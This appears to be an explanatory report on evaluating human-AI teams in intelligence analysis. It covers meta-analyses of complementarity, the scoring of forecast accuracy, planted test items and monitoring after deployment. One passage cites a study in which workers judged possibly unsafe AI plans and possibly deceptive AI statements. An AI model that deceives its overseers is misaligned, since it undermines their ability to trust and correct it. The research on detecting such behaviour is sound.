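*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone and how well the two did together. The analysis put different tasks on one scale using Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

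Teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The results varied with the task and with who was stronger:

| Experiments | Team compared with the better of the two alone (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
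| AI better than people | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks was based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, though the difference between creative and decision tasks was statistically significant. Choosing between "exercise" and "attack" is a decision task, and teams lost accuracy on those.

The split by relative strength fits the 200-case example. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite a study that used the same set-up for several tasks. When sorting bird pictures, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the team 90. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the team 69.

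These experiments are now dated, because most tested simple classifiers. The same researchers have since built a version of their analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two partners working alone (*g* = −0.35).

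The second figure comes from only 171 results, against 1,955 for the first, because so few experiments measured the AI alone. The comparison is also slightly biased against teams, since a partner that did well by luck is more likely to become the baseline. The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage of the automated review. Still, the two analyses agree, and they suggest that an agency should expect an aid to help its analysts but should not assume that analysts using the aid will do better than the aid alone.

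Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that dividing the work may not have caused the improvement, because those experiments may also have differed in other ways. The result still favours having the depot detector count vehicles and the analyst judge the army's intentions, rather than having both judge everything.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a team could gain by choosing correctly between human and AI answers. In its experiment, 416 online workers judged 3,957 items, such as AI plans that might be unsafe or AI statements that might be deceptive. Three people's votes decided the human answer to each item. Out of every 200 items, people and Anthropic's Sonnet were both right on about 100, only the people on about 25, only Sonnet on about 31, and neither on about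 44. Always choosing the right answer when the two disagreed would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3 per cent to 78.0.

When people instead saw Sonnet's three leading answers, with a reason for each, their overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5 to 61.7 per cent), but their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. A second method split each question into smaller ones with help from Google's Gemini. It raised overall accuracy to 64.5 per cent, so an agency that measured only the average would have concluded that it worked, but it also reduced people's accuracy on the items the AI got wrong.

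The order of the answers was random, so people couldn't simply pick the top one. Even so, when Sonnet's favourite was wrong and another answer on the list was right, people who chose from the list rarely chose the right one. They did so 11 per cent of the time in one set of deception questions. Displaying alternatives is therefore no guarantee that anyone will take them seriously. (The comparison between people with and without help was observational, so differences between the groups may explain part of these results.)

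Across 260 combinations of methods and data, Shi and colleagues found that software that chose between the human and AI answers scored an average of 0.3 points below the better single source. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reported a gain of 0.4 points in an earlier test with GPT-5-mini. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of items, and the AI's stated confidence poorly predicted which ones.

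The best evidence that a team can do better than either member alone comes from conversations between people and AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time. Their scores rose by an estimated 24 points when they worked with GPT-4o and 16 points with a small Llama model, even though the Llama model alone scored only 39 per cent. People also improved on questions the AI had got wrong alone, so conversation may help teams succeed in some of the 12 cases that the formula rules out.

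Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to the 2021 experiment with reviews and law-school questions described earlier, in which people couldn't reply to the AI. There, people with the AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. The comparison suggests that the depot analyst should be able to question the aid, which is possible with a language model but not with a bare label. But these were exam-style questions with checkable answers, and both models are now old. A conversation gives a model several attempts at a question, so a fair test would also give the aid several attempts when it works alone.

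People who did best alone did not always do best with the AI. The AI helped people more if they were better at working out what information it had, although these people were no better at solving problems alone. An agency therefore can't assume that its most accurate analyst will benefit most from a new aid.

Results in professional work are mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial in which AI opinions improved doctors' diagnoses, but the doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made inventory decisions with a language model's help did about 10 per cent better than either the people or the model alone, whichever did better.

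*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tests another approach, in which a person and an AI answer independently and a second person decides if they disagree, so the analyst doesn't have to weigh the AI's advice. On six existing data sets, two of them on geopolitical forecasts, the method was up to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgements.

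In the 200 cases, each with two possible answers, the analyst and the aid agree on 124 and are right on 112 of those. A second analyst who is right 70 per cent of the time would settle about 53 of the 76 disagreements correctly, for a total of about 165 correct answers, more than the aid gets alone. But if the second analyst repeats the first one's answer half the time, perhaps because they trained together, the total falls to about 153. The agency should choose a second analyst from another team and hide the first two answers from them.

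### Why intelligence is hard to score

All these experiments had known correct answers, which intelligence agencies often lack. According to Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, the office that grades American intelligence reports scores them against every analytic standard except accuracy.

Earlier attempts to score accuracy show why. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its assessments of communist intentions. It judged 25 correct, three incorrect and eight "not yet proved incorrect". Its success rate was either 69 per cent or, without the undecided eight, 89 per cent. Neither figure includes the Berlin blockade or the North Korean invasion of the South, which the committee had failed to foresee. The committee also admitted wording some judgements vaguely enough to allow a wide margin of error.

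The neighbouring army may never reveal why it gathered its vehicles at the depot, or may do so only when its archives open decades later. The warning can also change the outcome. If an agency gives ten correct warnings of attack and the government's reinforcements deter six of the attacks, the record will show four correct warnings and six false alarms. Riehle reports that an Estonian commander told his intelligence chief, "Failure is written into your job description," because a successful warning may look like a mistake.

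Agencies can reduce the second problem by also forecasting events that the government's response is less likely to affect. For example, they can score the forecast "A field hospital will arrive by Friday" within days, before reinforcements have had much effect. But somebody has to check that such events distinguish an attack from an exercise.

Some intelligence analysis can be scored for accuracy. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian analysts over about six years. The forecasts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases, and their Brier score was 0.074. A forecaster who always gave the overall frequency of the events would have scored 0.24.

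The analysts were less confident than their accuracy justified. Moving their stated probabilities closer to 0 or 100 per cent cut the average calibration error from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Here, expressing less doubt was an improvement, because the analysts had already been accurate enough to support it. (The researchers chose the adjustment using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it might help less with new ones. It also turned "90 per cent" into certainty, which would be a dangerous rule for warnings of war.)

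The 1,514 forecasts were only 39 per cent of the 3,881 judgements in the reports. About a quarter of the judgements explained events, and the study left these out. Others depended on a condition, had no number attached or were too vague to mark right or wrong. An answer to the depot analyst's main question, what the build-up is for, would be an explanation. So a team could have an excellent forecasting record without anyone knowing whether it understands its adversary's motives.

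Some people in the agencies oppose scoring forecasts and prefer to have experts review past reports. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, published by MITRE, argues that expert reviews alone often teach measurably wrong lessons, and offers a method for scoring forecasts made in vague words. A later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), translated words such as "likely" into numbers, but could use only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts.

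### Substitutes for a known outcome

Old cases with known outcomes are the closest substitute for real work. Testers can give analysts the reports that were available on a certain date and ask them to predict what happened next. But an analyst may recognise the case, and a language model's training data may include the outcome. Training on the outcome would inflate the model's score and make the analyst look less useful. Cases that never became public are safer. Changing the names helps only if the remaining details don't identify the case.

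The people who choose and grade the cases know how each case ended, which makes the right answer look more obvious than it was. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) describes research in which asking people to explain how they would have predicted other outcomes reduced this hindsight bias. Graders could try that exercise before deciding that an analyst should have seen an attack coming.

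Forecasting questions avoid hindsight because nobody knows the answers yet, and they can supply a lot of data. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) draws on more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years. An agency could run a smaller study with its own analysts, machine aid and secret reporting.

The questions have to be hard enough to separate good teams from bad ones. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) gave 26 small teams 30 questions from a betting market. The market's prices had a Brier score of 0.035, so most outcomes were fairly predictable, and a team that copied the prices would have done very well without any analysis.

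An agency can also plant test items in the analysts' normal work. It might insert an old image of a launcher under a net, or attach a wrong label to an image whose contents it has confirmed. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. This is the best substitute for directly measuring omission errors and loss of attention, because analysts are working a normal shift and don't know which items are tests.

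Planting two images a day would give 40 in a month of 20 working days. If the analysts missed ten, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 13 to 41 per cent, so one month's results give only a rough estimate. The software must also remove every planted item before it reaches a report or the archive, because a fake launcher reported to the minister could start a crisis. Planted items work best for objects in images, such as tanks, since convincing evidence of a general's secret intentions would be hard to fake.

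### Monitoring after deployment

A test before purchase measures how people use an aid they have just met. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials took account of how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. They propose measuring several effects separately. Suppose that, after six months, the agency has these results:

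| Analysts | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Never had the aid | 70% |
| Using it for the first time | 80% |
| Using it after six months with it | 76% |
| Working without it after six months with it | 64% |

The aid produces an immediate gain of 10 points, which falls to six as analysts get used to it, perhaps because they have stopped checking. But analysts who lose access do six points worse than those who never had it, which matters if an enemy might jam or corrupt the system.

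To measure all of this, the agency would give some analysts the aid throughout, give others none, and have the rest start or stop using it at different times. A unit of 15 analysts is too small to produce clear results, so several units would have to take part. The design assumes that the aid stays the same and gives a single recommendation. Suppliers update their models, which can change the mistakes the aid makes, so the agency should repeat at least a short test after each update.

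Simpler monitoring can run all the time. The software can record the aid's answer even when the analyst doesn't see it, along with the software version, the analyst's first judgement and the final report. If the truth about the depot emerges two years later, somebody can work out whether the analyst, the aid or the combination went wrong.

Managers should also review cases in which the analyst and the aid agreed. Most reviews start with disagreements, but an analyst who accepts everything the aid produces never disagrees with it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several remedies for rubber-stamping, including checking a sample of agreements, requiring written reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and keeping the workload low enough for people to think.

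A rising rate of agreement may mean that the aid has improved or that analysts have stopped checking its labels. Planting wrong labels can help the agency tell which. If agreement rises from 80 to 97 per cent and analysts still catch most of the planted errors, the aid has probably improved. If they now miss most of them, the agency should reduce the number of labels each analyst has to check, or stop counting the analyst's approval as a safeguard. It should decide in advance how many misses would trigger that change, because few managers will want to make it after a year of faster reports.
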